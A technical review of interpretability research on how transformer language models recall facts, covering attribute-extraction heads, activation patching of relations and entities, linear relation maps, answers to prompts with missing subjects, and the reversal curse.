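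Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent association. When an extraction occurred in GPT-2 XL, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the logit lens at the subject, but first in the attention layer's output. Extraction depends on both parts of the cue. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the extraction rate from 68% to 30%, and blocking the other tokens lowered it to 32%. Replacing the subject's state with its state from an early layer reduced extraction by up to half, so the enrichment that happens after that layer also matters.

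Some attention heads contain factual associations themselves. Multiplying a head's matrices by the vocabulary's token vectors gives a score for every pair of tokens, estimating how strongly attending to the first would promote the second. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head linked a token of the subject directly to the answer. For example, one head in GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". The scores are approximate because a head in the running model receives enriched states rather than bare token vectors.

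Other links in these heads look less like knowledge of particular entities. One head connects "Sven" with "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and another connects the "van" in the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch with "Amsterdam". These links would also produce an answer for a Sven or a van Limborch who never appeared in the training text. The extraction rate therefore does not show whether a correct nationality came from a fact about the person or from a sensible guess based on the name, and either can happen.

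Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) give a competing description of this last stage in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 225 prompts about the capitals of 15 countries. They found that certain attention heads carry the country's name, such as "France", to the final position, where a late MLP turns it into "Paris" by applying something like a function, get_capital(X). The country's name becomes prominent at the final position around layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

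The two descriptions are partly compatible. Lv and colleagues found that one of their name-carrying heads also produces some capitals on its own, and Geva and colleagues had found that MLPs do some of the extraction. Models probably use both routes, in proportions that vary with the model and the type of fact. Lv and colleagues, who checked their results on models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, also report that the final layer consistently lowers the score of the correct answer and favours common tokens. The final probability may therefore understate how strongly the middle layers favoured the answer.

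### The relation takes effect before the entity

Blocking attention shows when information travels, but not when it starts to determine the output. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) investigates this second question using activation patching at the final position. It tests four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight families of fill-in-the-blank prompts. Three families cover capitals, languages and chemical symbols, and the other five cover past tenses, present participles, plurals, comparatives and opposites. "Entity" here means whatever item the relation applies to, such as France or the verb "walk".

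Each test moves this state from one prompt, the donor, to another, the receiver. Suppose the receiver is a prompt for the capital of France. If the donor is a prompt for the language of France and the output changes from "Paris" to "French", the state has transferred the relation. If the donor is a prompt for the capital of Japan and the output changes to "Tokyo", the state has transferred the entity. Agarwal repeated this at every second layer and counted the relation or entity as having taken effect at the first tested layer where more than 40% of transfers succeeded, provided the next tested layer also exceeded 40%.

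| Model | Layers in the model | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect | Entity overtakes relation in the conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model, by 10 to 16 layers. The gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers at a threshold of 50%, but the order stayed the same at all four thresholds from 20% to 50%.

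In the conflict test, the two prompts differ in both entity and relation. The receiver is capital(France) and the donor is language(Japan). If the output remains "Paris", the patch had no effect. "French" means that the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's entity, and "Japanese" means that it gave the donor's whole answer. When Agarwal patched the middle layers, "French"-type outputs dominated, while patching the late layers produced mostly "Japanese"-type outputs. Patching with random noise almost never produced either type.

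The "French" result is more informative. The final position of the donor prompt had processed a question about Japan, but its state in the middle layers conveyed only that the answer should be a language. The model then took France from the receiver's prompt. At the layer where this effect peaked in each model, it occurred in 79% to 86% of cases, and the donor's complete answer appeared in at most 11%.

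The output "Japanese" is harder to interpret. If the late state held Japan separately from the relation, one might expect the model to sometimes output "Tokyo", which combines the donor's entity with the receiver's relation. Agarwal counts the donor's complete answer as a win for the entity, but a state that already contained the finished answer would produce the same result. That would fit Geva and colleagues' account, in which attention delivers an extracted attribute.

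The late arrival does not mean the model is slow to identify the entity. Agarwal also patched the state at the entity's own token, for instance replacing the state at "France" with the one at "Japan". In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to the donor's in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with about 2% for patches at the final position. In late layers, the rates were 2% to 4% at the entity's token and 88% to 97% at the final position.

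Agarwal concludes that the delay comes from routing information to the final position, not from obtaining it. The results from the first layers support only part of this. In those layers, the state at "Japan" mainly identifies the word, so patching it is close to rewriting the prompt. The patching result shows that the country's identity is available from the start, but not that the model has already retrieved "Tokyo".

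If the relation determines the kind of answer about ten layers before a particular entity has any influence, an incomplete prompt that asks about "this chief" without identifying the chief could still lead the model toward the name of a tribe. Agarwal's prompts all contained an entity, so the experiments do not test this.

### Relations as linear maps

If the state at "Miles Davis" contains his instrument, his birthplace and much else, the relation "plays the" has to single out "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated that operation is. Let s be the state at the last subject token in some intermediate layer, and o the final-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. Everything the network does in between is a nonlinear function of s. They tested whether, for a given relation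 r, a single matrix and a single vector can replace it:

o ≈ β Wᵣ s + bᵣ

The matrix Wᵣ and the vector bᵣ are the same for every subject. To find the matrix, the researchers took eight examples of the relation, calculated how o changes when s changes slightly in each, and averaged the results. They obtained the vector from the same examples. The constant β corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the size of the changes in o.

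They then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether it predicted the same first token as the full model. The main results are for GPT-J and 47 relations, including linguistic and commonsense associations as well as facts. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model for most subjects. It did much worse when they applied it to the subject's input vector instead of a state from a later layer, which again indicates that enrichment has to come first.

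The map also works in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues took o′ from a subject who does play the guitar, Cat Stevens, and changed the state of Miles Davis by

Δs = Wᵣ⁻¹ (o′ − o)

in practice with an approximate inverse, because small errors in the matrix would otherwise swamp the result. For many relations such edits changed the answer as intended. Relations that the formula predicted well were generally also those it could edit well (the correlation was 0.84). The model's own computation therefore seems to depend on the directions that the map picks out.

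For other relations the approximation fails. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The weakest results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer, and that it may spread the decoding over several. Even successful maps work only over a limited range of layers. The map for "plays the sport of" worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then deteriorated abruptly, perhaps because the later layers discard the subject's attributes to prepare for the next word.

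A map that works can recover an association from the subject's state even when misleading text keeps the model from outputting it. The researchers wrote twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the sentence a third time and had GPT-J complete it. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the map for the relation to the state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

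### What the words of the relation contribute

In the accounts so far, the subject supplies the candidate answers and the relation selects among them. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Relation Also Knows* (2024) that the relation supplies candidates too. They repeated causal tracing with the noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring states had an appreciable effect only at the relation's last token. They then listed 200 attributes for each relation, such as countries for "is a citizen of", and counted how many were among the top 50 tokens at that position. The count rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of 48, and it depended much more on the MLP layers than on attention.

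The right answer was on the relation's list for 68% of the facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 83% of those that GPT-J did. This suggests that the relation alone often narrows the choice to a list that contains the answer. But the relation's last token is also the final position in these prompts, where information from the subject arrives too, so the list may not come from the relation alone. A model that is about to name one country will rank other countries highly, regardless of what led it to that country.

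An editing experiment gives some separate support. ROME's key represents only the subject, and Liu and colleagues found that its edits can also change other facts about the same subject. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua. Their method, RETS, edits a later MLP at the last token of the relation and adds a constraint to protect other subjects. After a RETS edit, the model still answered "FC Barcelona". RETS preserved 79% of the tested unrelated facts about the edited subject in GPT-2 XL, compared with 41% for ROME. It generalised less well to rewordings (72% against 96%) and did somewhat more damage to facts about similar subjects. Without the constraint, that damage was severe. Edits at the subject tend to affect its other relations, while edits at the relation tend to affect other subjects, as one would expect if each position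 holds only part of the cue.

Popovič and Färber looked for the relation in the contributions of individual attention heads. They used sentences from Wikipedia, such as one describing a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff, and recorded the model's internal activity just before it named the second person. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on this activity to identify which of five relations the sentence expressed, using five examples of each. In four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probe was 90% to 91% accurate when given the contributions of all the heads separately, and 75% to 87% accurate when given the combined output of the attention layer. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probe could use only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first entity, which means that much of the information about the relation comes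 from other words.

With 16 relations the task became harder, and the results varied widely between relations. In the largest model, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". Probes were less precise for relations with many possible answers, similar to the failures of linear decoding for names of people and companies. They were also less precise when two entities typically stand in several relations at once, possibly because the model represents these relations in overlapping directions, though Popovič and Färber stress that their evidence is correlational.

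In one example, the probe identified the relation "crosses" partly from the phrase "crosses the river" and partly from the word "bridge", which tends to accompany the relation but does not state it. Such cues explained few of the mistakes, as at most 8% of the wrong classifications closely tracked words typical of the wrong relation. These figures describe the signals a trained probe uses, and the language model itself may rely on different ones.

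### From small models and templates to current assistants

The results above come from models of between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, and current flagship models are probably far larger. The order of events is the finding most likely to carry over to them. Geva and colleagues found it in two older GPT models, and Agarwal found it with a different method in four newer models from three developers. The exact layers do not carry over. Even in Agarwal's small sample, the relation took effect anywhere from a fifth to nearly half of the way through the network. The Qwen and GPT families also differ in how much they rely on MLPs or attention for a given step. Larger models may have more of the backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found, which would make any single route harder to isolate.

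The templates may be a bigger limitation than model size. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final position is part of the relation, so some of the relation is already present where the model predicts the answer. If a user asks an assistant "Which company owns Beats Music?", the software adds formatting tokens after the question, and the answer starts from the last of these. Attention then has to bring both the subject and the relation to that position. Agarwal lists natural questions, longer contexts and free-form reasoning as untested. Popovič and Färber used instruction-tuned models and varied sentences, which is closer to normal use, but their models still filled in blanks in a text they had just seen.

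Studying only the examples a model answers correctly can also favour easy cases. GPT-J correctly completed 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples that Hernandez and colleagues collected, and their maps describe only those. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines another set of CounterFact prompts, which researchers had filtered in the same way for GPT-2. It suggests that the filter left many prompts in which the subject's name already contains the answer, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. The same filter kept more prompts that required recall when applied to Pythia-6.9B, a larger model.

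The three-stage account describes successful recall from a complete cue. The experiments traced wrong answers through the network only for the prompts about Oslo, where the true answer was usually still recoverable. A wrong answer could come from a subject state that lacks the attribute, from a relation that selects the wrong attribute, or from heads that respond to part of a name. To tell these causes apart, researchers need prompts with one part of the cue removed or altered.

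## What the model outputs when part of the cue is missing

Removing "Michael Jordan" from "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" leaves only the relation, which still needs a sport to complete it. If the relation supplies candidate answers, as Liu and colleagues argue, the model can name a sport without the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that the relation supplies a great many candidates.

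### Four contributions to one answer

Researchers studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt, they listed attributes associated with the subject (Rome, ruins, Italy) and attributes that fit the relation (Egypt, Greece, Italy). The correct answer, in this case Italy, is on both lists.

To see what each part of the network adds, they used direct logit attribution, which applies the logit lens to the output of a single component. The final hidden state is a sum of such outputs, so the logit of a token v is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step:

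z(v) = Σ u(v) · c

Here u(v) is the output matrix's vector for v, and the sum runs over the outputs c of all components. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so Chughtai and colleagues could split each head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

The researchers classified the heads separately for each relation, using each head's average contribution to the right answer. A subject head gets more than ten times as much of its contribution from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and a relation head gets more than ten times as much from the relation's tokens as from the subject's. They called the rest mixed heads, and they admit that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

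| Component | What it mainly adds | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the relation | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| MLP layers at the final position | Many possible answers to the relation | 30% |

The shares are of the difference between the right answer's logit and the average logit, and they leave out several components that lower this difference. Disconnecting any of the four from the logits increased the model's prediction error on all eight relations tested, by very different amounts. For "plays the sport of", the error rose by 17% without the subject heads and by 483% without the MLPs.

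One mixed head shows the addition on a small scale. In the prompt about Jordan's sport, the relation's tokens contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The subject's tokens add 0.40 to "basketball" but less to "games", so "basketball" leads 1.43 to 1.35. The MLPs are much less specific. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the tokens they promote most include "Niger" and "Georgia", and they don't promote France in particular.

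### Subject heads misfire

A subject head generally adds the same attributes whatever relation the prompt specifies. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still substantially raises the score of "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. A head in layer 22 extracts basketball and no other sport, and it attends to Jordan's name regardless of the relation. When the researchers applied another sports head to the hidden state for the Colosseum, its top token was "fight".

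In the account by Geva and colleagues, the relation helps a head pick the right attribute from the subject's state. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that work this way, all concerned with countries. One of them attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city. In this model, the relation mostly works by adding its own candidate answers.

Misfiring does little harm when the cue is complete, because the subject and the relation both support the right answer. It does affect which wrong answers rank highest. For the Colosseum's country, the model ranks Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania fits only the relation, and Rome fits only the subject. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training doesn't remove misfiring because softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so small additions to wrong answers matter little as long as the right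 one has a clear lead.

### Taking the subject out of the sum

If contributions simply add up, omitting the subject removes some of them and leaves the rest in place. The three-fact memory described earlier shows what could happen. Suppose the training text mentions Jordan's sport three times, and the memory stores that fact three times. A query with the relation "sport" alone then returns a score of 3 for basketball, 1 for football and 0 for USA. The probability of basketball is

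p(basketball) = e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 20.1 / 23.8 ≈ 84%

with about 11% for football and 4% for USA. Nobody has named an athlete, but the memory strongly favours one sport. A query with "Jordan" alone also returns basketball, at 84%, with USA second.

A toy example from Chughtai and colleagues helps to show why the model always outputs an answer. To decide whether a number is divisible by six, a network could add 1 if the number is divisible by two, add 1 if it is divisible by three, and subtract 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of six, so a number that meets only one condition gets a "no". Softmax has no such threshold, so the three-fact memory would give each answer a probability of 33% even if the cue were entirely empty.

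The exact percentages should not be taken literally, because training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, here 75% for basketball and 25% for football. Basketball leads in either case. Given a prompt without a subject, a real model should usually produce an answer of the right type, and often one that is common for that relation. Agarwal found that the relation influences the final position before the entity does, which is compatible with this prediction but does not test it.

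Chughtai and colleagues did not directly test prompts without a subject either, but one of their checks on the mixed head that favoured basketball for Jordan comes close. They stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, which removed most of the information about the athlete that those tokens could carry. In the relation's part of the output, basketball then ranked first for the prompt about Jordan, baseball fourth for the one about the baseball player Mike Trout, and football tenth for the one about the quarterback Tom Brady. These ranks would fit a single default list with basketball at the top, but three prompts are too few to establish one.

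In the larger Pythia-6.9B, however, one relation head favours the right sport for each player. It reads only the relation's tokens, but information about the player has already reached them. When the researchers blocked that information, the head defaulted to promoting the same set of sports for every player. Cutting off the subject in this way is closer to the situation of an incomplete prompt.

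### Predictions with the subject masked

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced the subject of the prompt with a mask token, so that BERT-large had to complete a sentence like "[blank] was born in [blank]". They compared the resulting probabilities with the answers BERT gave when the subject was present.

The full prompts came from WIKI-UNI, a dataset built for the study. It covers the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for the masked prompt. BERT also overused a few answers. On average, its five most common predictions for a relation covered 52% of the WIKI-UNI questions, whereas the five most common correct answers covered only 8%. Its accuracy was 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, compared with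 30.4% on LAMA.

Cao and colleagues describe this behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the prompt determines a distribution of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. They also found that a prompt can score higher just because its default answers happen to match the dataset better. For the place where a person worked, the template "was born in" scored 40% on LAMA, while "used to work in" scored only 11%.

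"Guided guessing" probably understates the subject's role. The correlations compare totals over a whole relation, so they show that certain answers are popular, but not that BERT ignored the subject in any particular question. A model that gave the same answer to every WIKI-UNI question for a relation would be right less than 2% of the time, about a tenth as often as BERT. Some relations also had low correlations, which Cao and colleagues attribute mainly to subjects that indicate what type of answer to expect.

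Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured how uneven the default answers are. When the subject was masked in a sentence about religious affiliation, BERT-base, a smaller version of the model, gave "Christian" a probability of up to 90%. For each prompt, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one, which is zero if the model has no preference among the candidates. The average was well above zero for all three BERT-type models and all four kinds of prompt. But always choosing the most probable default answer would have scored only 5% on LAMA with the ordinary templates, compared with 37% for BERT-base's answers to the full prompts.

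They then tried to remove the default preference. They ran each prompt with and without its subject and subtracted one final hidden state from the other:

h̃ = h(subject, relation) − h(relation)

Multiplying by the output matrix is a linear operation, so this is the same as subtracting the logits for the incomplete prompt from those for the complete one. In the three-fact memory with basketball stored three times, the query (Messi, sport) gives 3 for basketball and 2 for football, while "sport" alone gives 3 and 1. Subtracting the second pair of scores from the first leaves 0 for basketball and 1 for football, so football scores higher.

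The subtraction also corrected some of BERT-base's answers. The religion of Albanians changed from "Christian" to "Muslim", and the position of the ice hockey goalkeeper Vladislav Tretiak changed from "midfielder" to "goaltender". On WIKI-UNI, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points in the BERT-type models. In Llama 2 7B, a more recent model that predicts the next token, it rose from 27.5% to 31.9% with the ordinary templates. Accuracy on LAMA fell, from 51.9% to 48.4% in Llama. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to questions where the default happened to be right.

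This is good evidence that the relation's own contribution can push a model away from an answer it could otherwise give. But Llama still got about two thirds of the WIKI-UNI questions wrong after the correction, so either most of its errors on complete prompts have other causes or the subtraction removes only part of the preference.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A default answer is sometimes right, so in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish such answers from recall in GPT-2 XL and in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They required a factual prediction to be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt, and as guesswork otherwise.

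To find answers based on heuristics, the researchers gave the models prompts about invented people. A confident answer about someone who does not exist cannot come from a memorised fact, so they looked for a cue in the wording. For instance, the name Kye Ji-Su can lead a model to answer "South Korea", and the phrase "was born in" can lead it to answer "London" whoever the subject is. For exact recall, they kept only confident, correct answers about subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and excluded any answer that a surface cue might explain. For comparison, they added ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact.

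Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL gave different results for each group. Only exact recall clearly showed the peak that Meng and colleagues had found, in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. Guesses depended mostly on late layers at the final position. No single position was decisive for heuristic answers. The researchers also blocked the final position's attention to different parts of the prompt and measured the largest drop in the predicted token's probability:

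| Kind of prediction | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Guesses therefore rely less on the subject than recalled facts do, and at least as much on the rest of the prompt. Blocking the subject had almost no effect on heuristic answers. Saynova and colleagues propose that late MLPs at the final position produce most guesses and heuristic answers. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that MLPs there promote many possible answers to the relation.

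These results also complicate the standard account of recall. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Geva and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, 510 can probably be answered with a heuristic, and 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the average still showed the usual peak at the subject, although two of the three types did not show it when analysed separately. A small classifier given only the tracing results distinguished the four kinds of prediction with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

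The categories are approximate because page views measure what a model has memorised only indirectly, and the filters for surface cues miss some cases. The results also changed when the researchers analysed high- and low-probability predictions separately. The study defines guesses as predictions that are unstable across rewordings, so their instability is not a separate finding.

The heuristic answers passed the rewording test even though the people were invented. Asking the same question in several ways can expose a guess, but it can miss a default answer that the model gives every time because of the relation or the style of a name. An incomplete prompt could lead to either a guess or a default answer.

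### Flat distributions and fluent sentences

A missing cue can leave several answers with similar probabilities. If the three-fact memory stores each fact only once, the query "sport" gives basketball and football 42% each and USA 16%. With 50 equally common tribes, a question about an unnamed chief could leave each tribe with 2%. The spread depends on how evenly the attributes of a relation appear in the training text and how much words like "chief" narrow them down. The model will still name a tribe, possibly a different one each time if it samples from the distribution.

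The words around the name can hide this uncertainty. Suppose a model answers in ten tokens. It gives nine of them a probability of 95% each, because the grammar makes them easy to predict, and gives the tenth, the name of the tribe, 10%. The geometric mean is about 76%, so the answer as a whole looks probable even though its only informative token is improbable.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, show that a model can have information about its own ignorance and still produce specific answers. They replaced real subjects with invented names of a similar style in prompts for the Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters). Searches of the models' training text confirmed that the invented names rarely or never appeared there. In the models with more than 2 billion parameters, a linear probe on the subject's hidden state scored above 90% at distinguishing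 real from invented subjects, on a measure where chance is 50%.

The completions hardly reflected this difference. The models preferred a specific place to a vague but safe phrase such as "a region in his country", whether or not the person was real. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models represent both whether they know an entity and how specific the next phrase will be, but do not connect the two. However, Pythia models are not trained as assistants, and an invented name, unlike a missing one, can suggest a country by its style.

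A related problem arises when a user gives a chat model reference material that covers only part of a question. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. After the researchers added one sentence telling the models to stay within the material, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The models could evidently avoid unsupported claims, but usually did not unless instructed to.

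## Direction, neighbours and chains of associations

A prompt that omits a name often gives an attribute, a related entity or a description instead. This can be enough for a program that searches a knowledge graph, because the program can follow a link from either end, inspect the entities around a node, and follow several links in a row. A language model can do only part of this from its weights, and which part depends on the text it learned the facts from.

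### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then asked who directed it. They put the name first in 30 facts and the description first in another 30, and added 30 paraphrases of each fact that kept its order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) answered correctly when the question had a new wording.

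| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model gave the correct name about the same probability as a randomly chosen one. In one run, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random name, and statistical tests found no difference in any run. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama 7B failed in the same way. Adding other facts in both orders, to show the models that such statements are reversible, did not help.

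The asymmetry is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent, it named the child in 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes only pairs that GPT-4 had already recalled in one direction. Llama base models, which were not used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent.

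Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained the models to identify half of the people from their attributes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Larger models, more people and several rewordings of each biography made no difference. Accuracy improved only when the training text gave some attributes before the name, which is the same order as in the question.

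Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in GPT-4 with famous texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. With Bible verses, it could find the previous verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

Some reversed questions have more than one correct answer. Reversing (Geronimo, tribe, Apache) gives a question about an Apache chief, and Cochise is as good an answer as Geronimo. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two ends of a statement does not always give a valid inverse, and that a test built this way may reward a model for reversals it should not make. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing facts in which each description was meant to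 fit only one person.

### Why training stores one direction

In the three-fact memory described earlier, adding the "Jordan" and "sport" columns gives basketball the highest score. One could also read along the basketball row and find a 1 under Jordan. In mathematical terms, this means multiplying by the transposed matrix:

Wᵀvⱼ = Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) kᵢ

The result is the key for every fact whose value resembles vⱼ. So the matrix contains the information, but a transformer multiplies by W and never by Wᵀ. To answer in the other direction, it needs another association, with basketball in the key and Jordan in the value.

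Ordinary training on "A is B" does not push a language model to learn the association from B back to A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. The update depends on how well the model predicted B from A. Predicting A from B would be useful later, but it does not affect the loss on that sentence. Berglund and colleagues also point out that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

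Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts gives every candidate name the same logit when it receives a reverse question. This matches the GPT-3 result, in which the right name was no more probable than a random one.

They also show that a model can learn the reverse direction without any reversed facts, if its training data include statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A small example, which simplifies their proof, shows how such an empty statement can help. Alice's husband is Bob, and each number is the strength of an association:

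| | Alice in the prompt | Bob in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as the answer | 1 | x |
| Bob as the answer | 1 | 1 |

The fact about Alice's husband provides the 1 at the lower left, and the identity statements provide the two 1s on the diagonal. No training sentence determines the upper-right entry, x, which the model needs to name Bob's wife. In this setting, gradient descent favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training raises x. Without the identity statements, nothing distinguishes Alice from any other possible wife.

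The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", which real models can satisfy only roughly. In an experiment with a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model, the identity statements raised success on real-world reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

### Learning to invert a relation

Other remedies train the missing direction more directly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that more ordinary text will not solve the problem, even at trillions of tokens, because of Zipf's law. A few items are very common and most are rare, so a rare fact may well appear in only one order. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal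 task for GLM, whose training objective differs from Llama's, and 0% for Llama.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model when such a remedy works. They trained models to fill in masked words as well as, or instead of, predicting the next token. On reverse questions about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues, BERT-large then scored 86.4% and Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%. When they never masked the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%. The remedy therefore works by training the model to make the reverse prediction.

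Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models' internal states for a fact and its reversal were far apart, though they should be closely related if a model stored a single fact it could use in both directions. They also subtracted the state for the reversed fact from the state for the original, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish this difference from the difference between two separate facts. Depending on the training method, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts or from pairs about the same entity. This suggests that the models store each direction separately, although the test would have missed a nonlinear link between them.

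A model might also fail to reverse a fact because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, they included the fact that A is the father of B but left out that B is the son of A.

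"Who is the son of A?" then requires an inference, but A still comes before B, as in the training text. "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference but reverses the order. With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of the inference questions correctly when the order matched the training text. They did far worse when it was reversed, and the drop was just as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", where the model has no inverse relation to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders.

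The models learned the inverse relations abruptly. Zhu and colleagues tested them on prompts with new names, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Models trained on 2,000 families completed almost none of these prompts correctly, while those trained on 10,000 completed about 95%. The 95% result required ten versions of the text about each family. With one version, accuracy on inverse relations was 13.5%. The pretrained GPT-2 small went from 6% to below 40% after training on 30,000 additional families, and reached 99% after 50,000.

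These prompts state the fact, and Zhu and colleagues concede that simple name matching may solve some of them. Berglund and colleagues also found that models easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Applying the rule to memorised facts is a separate ability. When the training set grew to 200,000 families, accuracy on inference questions about memorised families fell below 5%, probably because a network of fixed size could not memorise so many names.

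### Neighbouring entities

Two entities joined by a link in a knowledge graph are neighbours. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, asked whether a model that knows one of them well also tends to know the other. They turned triples from five knowledge graphs into statements and had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, mark each one true or false. An entity's score K(v) is the share of its triples that the model marks as true. Its similarity to its neighbours, which they call knowledge homophily, is

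H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u

Suppose a model accepts three of four statements about Geronimo, so his score is 0.75, and his two neighbours score 1 and 0.5. Both scores differ from his by 0.25, so his homophily is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. In the experiments, most entities had a homophily of around 0.8, and the average stayed above 0.5 for every model and graph. Entities with more links tended to have higher scores, probably because more text mentions them.

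High homophily can arise by chance if most entities have similar scores. A follow-up, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), therefore compared each entity with as many randomly chosen entities as it had neighbours. Real neighbours had more similar scores on every graph. However, this comparison doesn't account for the triple that links two entities, which counts towards both their scores. If neither has any other triple, the scores are identical by definition. All the statements were also true, so a model that accepted everything would show perfect homophily.

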